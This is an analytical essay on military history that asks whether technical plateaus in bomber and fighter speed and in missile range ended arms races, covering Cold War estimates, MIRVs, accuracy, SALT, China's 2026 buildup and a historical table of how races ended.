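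The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 bombers. The United States eventually built 744 B-52s. Congress gave the Air Force an extra $900 million in 1956, partly in response to a Soviet lead that never existed. As in 1939–41, analysts had estimated what a rival's factories could build and then assumed that the rival would build it.

American analysts erred in both directions. In his introduction to the Cold War chapters of the same volume, Thomas Mahnken cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's finding that the United States overestimated some Soviet arms programmes and substantially underestimated others.

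A plateau in bomber design probably would not have prevented the scare, which was about the number of Soviet bombers. Better information did more to end it. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. By the time the estimates came down, however, American officials had begun to worry about a Soviet lead in ballistic missiles.

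### The second plateau

The F-104 fighter could fly at Mach 2 in the late 1950s, and no Western fighter to enter service since has gone much beyond Mach 2.5. The P-51, F-15 and F-16 speeds below come from Loftin, the Crusader's figures come from This Day in Aviation, and the speeds for the last three aircraft are the Air Force's own, as reported by DefenseScoop (2025).

| Fighter | First flight | Top speed | Ceiling |
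|---|---|---|---|
| P-51D Mustang | 1943 | Mach 0.63 (437 mph) | About 42,000 ft |
| F-86 Sabre | 1947 | About Mach 0.9 | About 48,000 ft |
| F-104 Starfighter | 1954 | Mach 2 | About 58,000 ft |
| F8U-1 Crusader | 1955 | Mach 1.5 | 42,300 ft |
| YF-12A (prototypes only) | 1963 | Mach 3.1 | Above 80,000 ft |
| F-15 Eagle | 1972 | Mach 2.5 | 63,000 ft |
| F-16A Fighting Falcon | 1974 | Mach 2 | Above 50,000 ft |
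| F-22 Raptor | 1997 | Above Mach 2 | Above 50,000 ft |
| F-35A Lightning II | 2006 | Mach 1.6 | Above 50,000 ft |
| F-47 | Due in 2028 | Above Mach 2 | Not public |

Engineers could build faster aircraft, as the YF-12A shows. Its sister aircraft, the SR-71, flew reconnaissance missions at Mach 3.2. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* explains why bombers and fighters did not follow.

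Flying above Mach 1 takes extra fuel because the aircraft constantly makes shock waves, which drain energy from it. Early designs for the B-70, a supersonic American bomber, needed so much fuel that they weighed up to 750,000 pounds, about 50% more than a B-52. Designers later found a new way to get lift from the shock waves, which made it possible to design a bomber that could cruise at Mach 3, so fuel alone does not explain why aircraft stopped getting faster.

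Aircraft get hotter as they fly faster. When air comes to rest against an aircraft, the air's absolute temperature rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2M², where M is the Mach number. If the surrounding air is at −56°C, this gives about 117°C at Mach 2, 214°C at Mach 2.5 and 387°C at Mach 3.2. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose too much strength at speeds much above Mach 2. Lockheed used titanium for the SR-71 instead, but a drill bit that cut easily through aluminium wore out after seventeen holes in titanium. Titanium parts also failed until the company stopped washing them in chlorinated tap water.

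Competition moved to missiles. Ballistic missiles were competing with bombers for money, and in 1959 the Eisenhower administration cut a planned fleet of 62 B-70 bombers to a prototype. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 at about 70,000 feet, the height at which the B-70 would have flown. President John F. Kennedy confirmed the cut in 1961.

**Cost.** The Air Force wanted 93 fighters based on the YF-12A to defend the United States against Soviet bombers. In one test, a YF-12A flying at Mach 3.2 hit a target drone 120 miles away. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, judged that slower and cheaper interceptors were good enough for the threat. Congress voted money for the aircraft, but McNamara refused to spend it. He then had the tools for making the related SR-71 cut up and sold for scrap.

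Speed was also of little use in a dogfight. At a given angle of bank, an aircraft's turning circle grows with the square of its speed. When the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight, the turn's radius is about 1.5 kilometres at Mach 0.9 and 11 kilometres at Mach 2.5. A pilot who wants to get behind an opponent therefore has to slow down.

The second plateau was thus due partly to physical limits and partly to a judgement that more speed was not worth the cost. Going another Mach number faster had become very expensive just as missiles were making the extra speed less useful.

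### What replaced speed

After the U-2's loss, the Air Force planned to get its bombers past Soviet radar by flying them long distances at treetop height. The old B-52 did this well enough to stay in service, and designers of later bombers such as the B-1B also emphasised low flying.

Fighters became more agile. In Vietnam the American F-4 was less manoeuvrable than the Soviet-built MiG-21, so the US Air Force asked for a fighter that could outmanoeuvre any existing or foreseeable rival. The result was the F-15, which had a large wing for its weight and very powerful engines so that it could turn tightly without losing height. Fear of a rival's better weapon still drove the competition, which was now over agility instead of speed.

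Missiles and radar let a pilot attack from much farther away. The F-14, a naval fighter that first flew in 1970, could track 24 targets at up to 100 miles and fire long-range missiles at six of them at once. A fighter whose missiles fly several times faster than its target has much less need to chase it. Air forces also invested in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar, and then in stealth, which uses special shapes and materials to make an aircraft harder for radar to detect.

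Range is now a priority too. The Air Force lists the F-22's combat radius as 590 nautical miles and the F-35A's as 670, while the F-47's should exceed 1,000. One likely reason is that American aircraft in the Pacific would have to fly far from their bases or refuel within reach of Chinese missiles.

The speed plateau only partly explains these changes. Radar and guided missiles were already under development when aircraft were getting faster every year, and they would have attracted money anyway. The plateau made the choice to fund them easier, because an air force could no longer gain an advantage simply by ordering a faster aircraft.

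### Fewer aircraft at higher prices

Kaldor's figures suggest that competition in quality made each aircraft much more expensive. The prices below are not adjusted for inflation and cover slightly different things, but the increase is far too large to be explained by those differences.

| Fighter | Number | Approximate price each |
|---|---|---|
| P-51 | About 15,000 built | $50,000 in 1945 |
| F-15 | 941 built or ordered by mid-1980 | $30 million in 1998 prices |
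| F-22 | About 185 in the fleet | $143 million |
| F-47 | At least 185 planned | $300 million |

The last price is a press estimate from 19FortyFive (2026). It fits the forecast of Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, who expected each aircraft to cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Next-Generation Air Dominance Program*. Consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, so at the press estimate an F-47 would cost about 300 times as much as a P-51 after adjusting for inflation.

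A more expensive aircraft can still be better value. In 1938 the RAF calculated that dropping 4,000 tons of bombs would take either 3,584 medium bombers, costing £79 million, or 896 heavy bombers, costing £47 million. Each heavy bomber cost about 2.4 times as much but carried four times the load. In about 1990, Invention & Technology repeated a claim that six F-16s could do the work of a hundred Second World War B-17 bombers.

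But even a very good aircraft can be in only one place at a time, and a fleet of 185 cannot absorb many losses. The rising price of crewed fighters is one of the main reasons for building cheaper aircraft to fly with them.

### The race in 2026

The United States chose Boeing to build the F-47 in March 2025, a decision the previous administration had put off. The programme had $3.45 billion for 2026, and the Air Force had asked for more than $5 billion for 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*). The aircraft had not flown by October 2026, but Boeing was already spending billions of dollars on expanding its factories in St. Louis (Trevithick, 2026, *How The Groundwork For F-47 Flight Testing Is Being Laid*).

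The Air Force promotes the F-47 mainly on qualities other than speed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Awards Contract for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) Platform, F-47* lists stealth, long-range strike and "sensor fusion", which combines data from several sensors into one picture. Its published top speed, above Mach 2, is the same as the F-22's.

Even the United States is struggling to pay for two such fighters at once. Air Data News reports that the White House asked for $140 million for the Navy's version in 2027, down from about $1.7 billion in 2026, partly because it feared that two programmes would strain the industry.

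The Air Force also wants uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. The Congressional Research Service lists air combat, ground attack, reconnaissance and electronic warfare among their possible missions. AI software would let them take direction from human pilots. The Air Force hopes they will enlarge its fleet and protect pilots at a lower cost than more fighters would. Companies are also investing their own money. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48 Flies for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports the first flight of one such aircraft, which Northrop Grumman funded.

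China is moving in the same direction. In December 2024, people photographed two new Chinese combat aircraft in flight, both without tails, which helps with stealth. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several large uncrewed combat aircraft, including types meant to fly with crewed fighters. China publishes little about their performance or cost, so they are hard to compare with American designs.

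Cheaper uncrewed aircraft could make numbers important again in air competition, where quality has mattered most for decades. If they work, the side with more factories may gain more from them than the side with the best fighter.

### Fear, and the wrong measure

The fear that bombers alone could quickly win a war faded, but it largely moved to ballistic missiles. These had become the greater danger by the late 1960s, when McNamara was willing to do without the best available defence against Soviet bombers. That decision would have been hard to imagine in Britain in 1935.

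A narrower fear, of losing control of the air in a war, has lasted. It led to the F-15 in the 1970s and the F-47 today. Fighters had stopped getting much faster more than sixty years before the government announced the F-47, yet Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised that the new aircraft would let the United States project power "unimpeded, for generations to come".

Speed was a reasonable measure of a fighter when its pilot had to catch a bomber and shoot it down with guns, but it became a poor one once missiles could chase the target instead. Between 1960 and 2026, fighters improved enormously in what they could detect, how far away they could attack and how well they could hide. Air power as a whole never reached a plateau in military usefulness, so its history cannot show how rivals behave when a weapon really stops improving.

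## Did the missile race subside once missiles could reach any target?

The missile race subsided only in part. By about 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union could each hit the other's cities with missiles, so more range added little. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, and Americans became less afraid of war. But both superpowers went on to put more warheads on each missile and make the warheads more accurate. By the late 1970s some American strategists feared a surprise attack that would destroy most of the country's land-based missiles.

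### Far enough

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, and rivals rarely need that much range. A missile in North Dakota with a range of about 11,000 kilometres could reach every part of the Soviet Union. The Soviet R-7, which first flew in 1957, was the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Its range of about 8,000 kilometres was slightly more than the distance from Moscow to Washington.

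Range mattered for longer with submarine missiles, because it stops mattering only when a missile can reach its targets from somewhere safe. The first American one, the Polaris of 1960, could fly only about 2,200 kilometres, so submarines had to patrol fairly near the Soviet coast. By 1980 the Trident could fly more than 7,000, so submarines had far more ocean to hide in. China still has this problem. In July 2026 it fired a submarine missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, identify it as probably a JL-2, which can reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with a longer-range missile.

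The superpowers began competing to protect their missiles from attack almost as soon as the missiles had enough range, because early ICBMs were easy to destroy before launch. The R-7 and the American Atlas used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to fuel them shortly before launch. Many also stood above ground, where one bomb could destroy them. The American Minuteman, in service from 1962, burned solid fuel, so it could be stored in an underground silo for years and launch within about a minute of an order. Missiles on submarines were safer still, because an enemy had to find the submarines first.

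### The missile gap

In October 1957 an R-7 put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was about to pull ahead in missiles. Over the next two years, U.S. intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets might have hundreds of ICBMs by the early 1960s. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The missile gap favored the United States. The R-7 was too large and took too long to prepare for launch to justify building many, and the Soviet Union had put very few into service. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official American estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Analysts had assumed, as they had with bombers, that a rival would build whatever it could.

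Better information ended the scare but not the build-up. Kennedy had already sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union was short of ICBMs but had plenty of medium-range missiles. In 1962 it secretly moved some to Cuba, within reach of much of the United States, probably in part to redress the balance. After it had to withdraw them, it built ICBMs on a huge scale. The scare, though based on Soviet missiles that did not exist, thus helped to bring about a large Soviet ICBM force a few years later.

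### More warheads on the same missiles

Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, finds that American missile deployment levelled off in 1967 and that the Soviet Union passed the United States in total delivery vehicles in 1970. The figures below are rounded, and the Soviet ones are Western estimates. Launchers are silos and submarine tubes. Strategic warheads are those that missiles and long-range bombers could carry to the other superpower. The total stockpile also includes artillery shells, depth charges, air-defence warheads and spares.

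| | | 1967 | 1970 | 1972 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | United States | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,700 |
| | Soviet Union | 680 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Strategic warheads | United States | 4,500 | 4,000 | 5,700 | 9,200 |
| | Soviet Union | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Total stockpile | United States | 31,300 | 26,000 | 26,500 | 24,100 |
| | Soviet Union | 8,400 | 11,700 | 14,500 | 30,000 |

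The missile race continued through the 1970s, when the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled and the Soviet number more than tripled. This growth doesn't show up in the number of American launchers, which stopped rising in 1967. The total American stockpile also peaked that year and then shrank, but mainly because the United States retired short-range weapons.

The United States chose to pause its launcher buildup. Industry could have built thousands more Minutemen, and the Air Force wanted them, but McNamara refused because extra warheads on cities would have added so little damage. Spending fell as a result. According to Jennings, the American budget for strategic nuclear forces peaked at about $11 billion in 1962 and stayed at $7–8 billion from 1965 to 1973. This is good evidence that governments can stop when one more weapon would not help, as Fearon's model predicts.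 But the Soviet Union, which was behind, did not stop when the United States did.

The extra American warheads came mostly from the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases them one at a time towards different targets. The Minuteman III, in service from 1970, carried three. The Poseidon submarine missile carried about ten, and Jennings credits it with most of the increase. The United States adopted MIRVs partly because more warheads would be harder for the Soviet defence system around Moscow to stop. The total explosive power of the American arsenal still fell, because the new warheads were much smaller than the old bombs.

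The Soviet Union overtook the United States in launchers without a war, although the prospect of being overtaken by a rival had tempted Germany's generals to attack first before 1914. The obvious difference is that no American attack in 1969 could have prevented Soviet retaliation.

### Accuracy as a substitute for numbers

Two quantities determine whether a warhead destroys a silo. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion will destroy it, which depends on the size of the explosion and the strength of the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy. If a missile has a CEP of 200 metres, half its warheads land within 200 metres of the aim point. Assuming that misses scatter evenly in every direction in the usual bell-shaped pattern, *Notes on Firing Theory* gives a formula that amounts to this:

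kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

Suppose the lethal radius is 200 metres and the CEP is 400 metres. LR/CEP is then 0.5, its square is 0.25, and 0.5 to the power 0.25 is 0.84, so the warhead has a 16 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If engineers halve the CEP to 200 metres, the chance rises to 50 per cent. If they halve the CEP again, to 100 metres, the chance rises to 94 per cent.

| CEP | One warhead | Two warheads at the same silo |
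|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 16% | 29% |
| 200 metres | 50% | 75% |
| 100 metres | 94% | 99.6% |

Because the ratio is squared, halving the CEP does as much as firing four times as many warheads. A bigger bomb also helps, but lethal radius grows only with roughly the cube root of explosive power, so doubling the radius takes a bomb about eight times as powerful. Improving accuracy was therefore by far the best way to improve a weapon meant for silos. It made almost no difference to a weapon meant for cities, where a miss of a kilometre would save few people.

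The first ICBMs had CEPs of several kilometres, and the American MX of 1986 had one of about 100 metres. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie argues that organisations and politics shaped this improvement, and that it was neither natural nor inevitable. The early Polaris fits that view. The US Navy meant it mainly to retaliate against cities and could accept a fairly large error, whereas it later built the Trident II to destroy silos. If MacKenzie is right, governments could have declined to pay for greater accuracy, which makes the missile race a case of displacement by choice.

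MIRVs made accuracy more threatening. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each silo it destroys, so attacking does not improve its position. With ten accurate warheads on each missile, an attacker could aim two warheads at each of 500 silos using 100 missiles. The Soviet Union had 308 missiles of its heaviest type, the SS-18, most of which carried up to ten warheads. Those missiles alone carried enough warheads to aim nearly three at every American silo.

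In the late 1970s, some American strategists warned of a "window of vulnerability". They worried that the Soviet Union could destroy most American ICBMs and then threaten American cities if the United States fought back. Neither side's missiles flew noticeably farther than before, and the number of American launchers had barely changed in ten years. But fear of a decisive advantage had returned because of progress that couldn't be measured by counting silos.

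### Could a first strike disarm the other side?

Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, accept that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could have disarmed the other by attacking its nuclear forces (a "counterforce" strike). There were too many targets, and the missiles were too inaccurate. Lieber and Press argue that disarming strikes have since become possible because guidance and sensors have improved while arsenals have shrunk. In 2006 they ran the kind of model that Cold War analysts had used to show that a first strike would fail. Their results suggested that an American strike could destroy even Russia's arsenal.

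The Belfer Center's 2017 policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. By the formula above, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP rose about fivefold.

Some of this improvement took place inside missiles that looked the same from outside. According to CNAS (2022), the United States started no major nuclear modernisation for three decades but did upgrade parts, including Minuteman III's guidance and the fuze of a submarine warhead. The new fuze adjusts the height of the explosion to make up for some of the missile's error. The Minuteman III has been in service since 1970 (Kroenig 2018, *The Case for the US ICBM Force*). An observer who judged by the missile's age would have dated the plateau to about 1970 and badly underestimated what the missile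 could do.

Even a 90 per cent chance of destroying each silo is not enough to disarm a rival. Suppose an attacker fires one such warhead at each of 200 silos. On average, 20 survive. With two warheads per silo, 2 survive on average, and the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200. With three, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. These figures assume that misses are independent and that the defender does not launch first. A single surviving missile could still destroy a city. Analysts have modelled such exchanges between the superpowers in more detail. Leitenberg (2026) surveys more than 40 of these models and observes that constraints which weaken an American strike would weaken a Soviet one just as much.

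Silos are also the easiest targets. The usual reply to fears of a first strike is that submarines and mobile missiles would survive it. In 1983 a commission appointed by President Ronald Reagan played down the window of vulnerability, partly because the Soviet Union had no way to destroy silos, bombers and submarines together. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) argue that the United States could deter attacks with submarines alone and save about $20 billion a year. In their view, the United States has three kinds of nuclear force because the armed services competed for the mission, and the strategic arguments came afterwards.

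The central question in this debate is how well submarines and mobile missiles can hide. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence tracked both far better than most experts believed. Lieber and Press add that at times in the Cold War, the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But following submarines in peacetime is easier than sinking all of them within minutes, before any can fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition controlled the air but still had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors are much better now, but Lieber and Press concede that finding hidden forces remains hard and that a determined state can still protect its arsenal.

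A government that thinks a first strike against it might work will spend money to prevent one, whether or not it is right. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the means of finding them as two systems that evolve together. When one side builds a better radar satellite, the other needs better decoys, and the first then needs a better satellite. The size of the Earth limits how much range a missile needs, but this contest has no similar limit. The ability to find and destroy an enemy's missiles kept improving after range plateaued, and by the 1970s it mattered more than range.

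### What the treaties froze

In May 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the number already built or under construction. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defences against missiles.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
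| Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Defensive sites | 2, then 1 from 1974 | 2, then 1 from 1974 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |

The United States accepted fewer launchers because it led in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not cover. The agreement did not limit accuracy either. Satellites could count silos but could not show how many warheads a missile carried or how accurate they were. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, where competition had nearly stopped, but not warheads or accuracy, where it was speeding up.

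The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them soon afterwards. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so the United States, which had developed MIRVs first, came to worry that its own silos were vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for the United States, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. The Interim Agreement pushed competition into whatever it did not cover, as the naval treaties of the 1920s had. This happened faster with missiles because fitting new warheads to a missile takes less time than building a cruiser.

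Gray thought that the SALT agreements merely recorded the existing balance. That seems about right for launchers. The United States had stopped adding them five years earlier without any treaty, and the Soviet Union was close to its ceiling. The freeze probably discouraged Moscow from going far beyond that ceiling, but nobody can say how far it would have gone without the freeze.

The ABM Treaty did more, by keeping defences tiny. A country with a good defence might be tempted to strike first and rely on the defence to stop the few missiles its victim had left. Its rival would then want many more missiles, so that enough would get through. The treaty removed that reason to build warheads, though it came too late to stop MIRVs. Moscow may also have signed, as Gray argues, because the Soviet Union was close to a decade behind in this technology and the treaty closed off a contest it was losing.

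A second agreement, SALT II, limited missiles with MIRVs in 1979. The United States never ratified it, though both sides largely kept to it until 1986. Treaties began to cut strategic warheads only in 1991, when the Cold War was ending. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller powers such as North Korea.

### Testing Huntington on the missile race

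Richard Jennings, an American army colonel, tried to use the first 28 years of the Cold War to test Huntington's view that qualitative arms races are safer than quantitative ones. He counted a race as quantitative if one side's arms grew by at least 5 per cent a year for at least three years and its rival responded in kind. He counted it as qualitative if new weapons made the old ones obsolete every five years on average.

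Jennings found an intense quantitative race in 1949–53 and possibly a milder one in 1961–68. After 1968 the numbers race was largely one-sided, because the Soviet Union kept building after the United States had stopped. The qualitative race had never let up, with six revolutionary changes in strategic weapons since 1945, or one every four to five years. The Soviet Union trailed in nearly all of these changes and, he thought, made up for some of its lag by building more weapons.

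Jennings measured fear with American opinion polls. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the Soviet Union rose from 5 per cent in 1954 to 17 in 1967 and 34 in 1973. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the share who thought a peaceful settlement impossible jumped from 37 per cent to 50 within weeks, then fell back. He concluded that the evidence gave Huntington's theory qualified support, because a mainly qualitative race had coincided with rough parity and lower tension.

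Jennings's qualifications matter more than the support his findings offer. He acknowledged that his thresholds were arbitrary, and that the Soviet Union may have been cautious because of its quarrel with China or because both superpowers were vulnerable to retaliation. His classification of MIRVs is also debatable. He leaned towards calling them an improvement in quality, which is why his numbers race ends in the 1960s. But he admitted that the race was still going on if measured by the number of weapons that could hit the enemy's homeland.

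The dates also limit what we can infer from his polls about a plateau. By his account, fear had been declining since about 1951, long before the number of launchers levelled off, so the levelling cannot have started the decline. His data also stop in 1973, at the height of détente. He expected tension to stay moderate and the numbers race not to resume. Within seven years the Soviet Union had more than doubled its strategic warheads and invaded Afghanistan, and American fears of a first strike were high. Parity in launchers coincided with a calm period but did not make it last.

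### The competition in 2026

China is the clearest recent test of whether a nuclear power stops building once it has enough. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) argues from Chinese-language sources that China has stopped once, in the 1980s. Its early leaders measured the force by the cities it could destroy, and Mao said in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs would be enough for a country like West Germany. When China could strike back at Soviet cities, it judged its force sufficient, stopped expanding it, and stopped producing nuclear material.

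The missile race has since started again. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, and since 2020 it has built some 320 silos in three desert fields. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Choi (2026) reports in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that SIPRI thinks China may also be deploying more of its warheads. These numbers are still far below the several thousand the United States and Russia each have.

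Zhang attributes the build-up to a change of adversary. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main opponent, and a force built to hit Moscow was nearly useless against the United States. Accurate American weapons and missile defences might also leave China with too few missiles to retaliate. Many in Washington suspect instead that China wants parity, or wants to coerce its neighbours. Chinese sources cannot settle the matter, because China's leaders have an interest in presenting the build-up as defensive. The 320 new silos cannot settle it either, since they are consistent with both fear of a first strike and a desire for a much larger force.

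According to Zhang, China is using warhead designs that it finished before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996. A country can therefore more than double its arsenal during a plateau in warhead design. The designs had been good enough for decades, but China's judgement of whom it faced and how many of its missiles would survive an attack had changed.

Hypersonic weapons are another response to missile defence. Ordinary ICBM warheads already come down at more than twenty times the speed of sound, well above the hypersonic threshold of five times. Hypersonic glide vehicles are new because they fly lower than ballistic warheads and can turn on the way, so radar detects them later and their path is hard to predict. Russia has had one, the Avangard, in service on ICBMs since 2019. The Avangard adds little for now, because the United States has only a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles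 and Russia's older missiles could overwhelm them, but it would be more useful if American defences grew.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a nationwide missile defence that includes interceptors in space, at a stated cost of $175 billion. No treaty now limits such a system. Zhang expects the size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on the defences and counterforce weapons that the United States builds. The ABM Treaty was based on similar reasoning.

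No treaty limits American and Russian strategic weapons either. The last one, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should already have begun (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

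Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on launchers in 1972, after catching up. If China follows the same course, it has little reason to accept a ceiling until it has many more missiles or is confident that enough of its current ones would survive an attack.

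## What has ended arms races?

Of the twelve arms races with a recorded ending in the best-known list, five ended in war, three ended in arms control, and four faded away. Money, politics and more dangerous enemies explain more of these endings than technical maturity, which does not clearly explain any of them. However, the list is short and its dates are debatable.

### Thirteen races since 1840

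Huntington listed thirteen arms races in his 1958 essay, and the editors of the 1987 reprint added how each had ended and whether it had been a race in numbers or in quality. They credited these judgements to Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University "and others".

| Rivals | Arms | Dates | Kind of race | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain | Naval | 1840–66 | Quantitative, then qualitative | Petered out |
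| France, Germany | Land | 1874–94 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Britain, France and Russia | Naval | 1884–1904 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Argentina, Chile | Naval | 1890–1902 | Both | Arms control |
| Britain, Germany | Naval | 1898–1912 | Quantitative, then qualitative | Petered out |
| France, Germany | Land | 1911–14 | Quantitative | First World War |
| Britain, United States | Naval | 1916–30 | Both, then quantitative | Arms control |
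| Japan, United States | Naval | 1916–22 | Both | Arms control |
| France, Germany | Land | 1934–39 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union, Germany | Land | 1934–41 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Germany, Britain | Air | 1934–39 | Both | Second World War |
| United States, Japan | Naval | 1934–41 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union, United States | Nuclear | From 1946 | Mainly qualitative | Unfinished in 1987 |

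The editors calculated that races ending in war lasted about 5 years on average, races influenced by arms control about 10, and races that petered out about 20. (They wrote that five races petered out, but their table lists only four.) They saw this as some support for Huntington's view that the danger of war falls as a race goes on.

That support is weak because the five races ended in only two wars. The Second World War ended four of them, and Huntington dates all four from 1934. The five-year average therefore mostly measures the time between 1934 and the outbreak of that war.

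The lengths also depend on where one race stops and the next begins. If the French and German army buildups from 1874 to 1914 count as a single race with a lull in the middle, that race lasted forty years and ended in war. The American and Japanese naval buildups could likewise count as one 25-year race instead of two short ones. Races that fade are especially hard to date because no declaration of war or treaty marks their end.

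Even with perfect dates, it would be hard to tell how a race's length affects its outcome, because a war cuts a race short. Suppose every race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in war each year, and any race still going after 20 years ends peacefully. About 64 races in 100 would then end in war, after about nine years on average, and the other 36 would last 20 years. The peaceful races would be much longer, even though the yearly risk of war stayed the same throughout every race.

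Long races may also end peacefully because the dispute behind them is fading. *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration*, a statistical study of 63 enduring rivalries, found that rivalries become more likely to end the longer they last. The most likely causes of an ending were domestic politics and how much the disputed issue mattered to the rivals.

The list's closest measure of technical maturity is its column on the kind of race. Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the other six finished races. This suggests that a plateau could be dangerous if races in mature weapons are mostly quantitative. But three of those four races ended in the same war, and states can compete in numbers while their weapons are still changing, as armies did with tanks in the 1930s.

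### What stopped the building

Stevenson writes in the conclusion to the volume by Mahnken and colleagues that arms races can end through agreement, exhaustion, a switch to another arms competition, or a combination of these. Several causes usually operate at once, but one is easier to see in some races than in others.

**One side outbuilt the other** in the Anglo-German naval race, which shows that a race can end this way while the fear behind it remains. Britain entered the First World War with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany with 26. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost immediately that Britain would win, but German naval leaders struggled to admit it. Navy leagues, fleet reviews and ship launches kept the public hostile after the contest was decided. Fear that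 Germany was losing its place as a world power contributed to its risk-taking in July 1914.

**Money ran short** in the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Stevenson thinks that financial crisis played a larger part there than in Germany before 1914. Soviet and American assessments both suggested that the advantage was moving to the West, in nuclear weapons and in Central Europe. The United States could borrow to pay for its build-up, while Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had good reason to stop. Richardson knew of no state that an arms race had bankrupted, so exhaustion probably ends races when leaders decide that the next round is not worth the cost. American progress in accuracy made the next round look worse to Moscow, whereas a plateau would have made it easier to keep up.

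**A political settlement** ended the naval arms race between Argentina and Chile in 1902. The 1987 table lists their agreement as arms control, but the naval limits might not have lasted if the boundary dispute had continued.

**More dangerous enemies** helped end the naval rivalry between Britain and the United States. The London treaty of 1930 had already settled their dispute over cruisers, and Huntington thought the rise of worse threats in the mid-1930s removed whatever rivalry was left. Both countries soon built more warships, but to counter Germany and Japan rather than each other.

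**A change of regime** calmed the Anglo-French naval race in 1848, but only until Napoleon III revived it. New governments can also restart a race, as those in Germany and Japan did in the 1930s.

**A treaty** stopped the battleship race between the United States, Japan and Britain in 1922, while ships were still getting bigger and more heavily armed. Such treaties are unusual. Coe and Dalton (2023) count only two periods with serious efforts to limit arms comprehensively, one among the major powers between the world wars and the other between the superpowers at the beginning of the Cold War.

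*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) examines why some rivals negotiate and others do not by comparing the Soviet–American nuclear race, which produced many arms talks, with a nineteenth-century Anglo-French naval race, which produced none. It considers three possible reasons: whether the rivals had a standard for comparing their forces, how good their intelligence was, and whether they linked the arms race to their wider diplomatic relations. Only the third explained much of the difference. The superpowers made arms part of their general diplomacy, while Britain and France largely kept the two separate.

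If that is right, a plateau that makes weapons easier to count will not be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Rapid innovation may even help, by convincing both sides that neither can win. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT, thought "the most likely outcome of the strategic technology race was stalemate". But innovation can also make forces too hard to compare, and two cases are too few to establish a rule.

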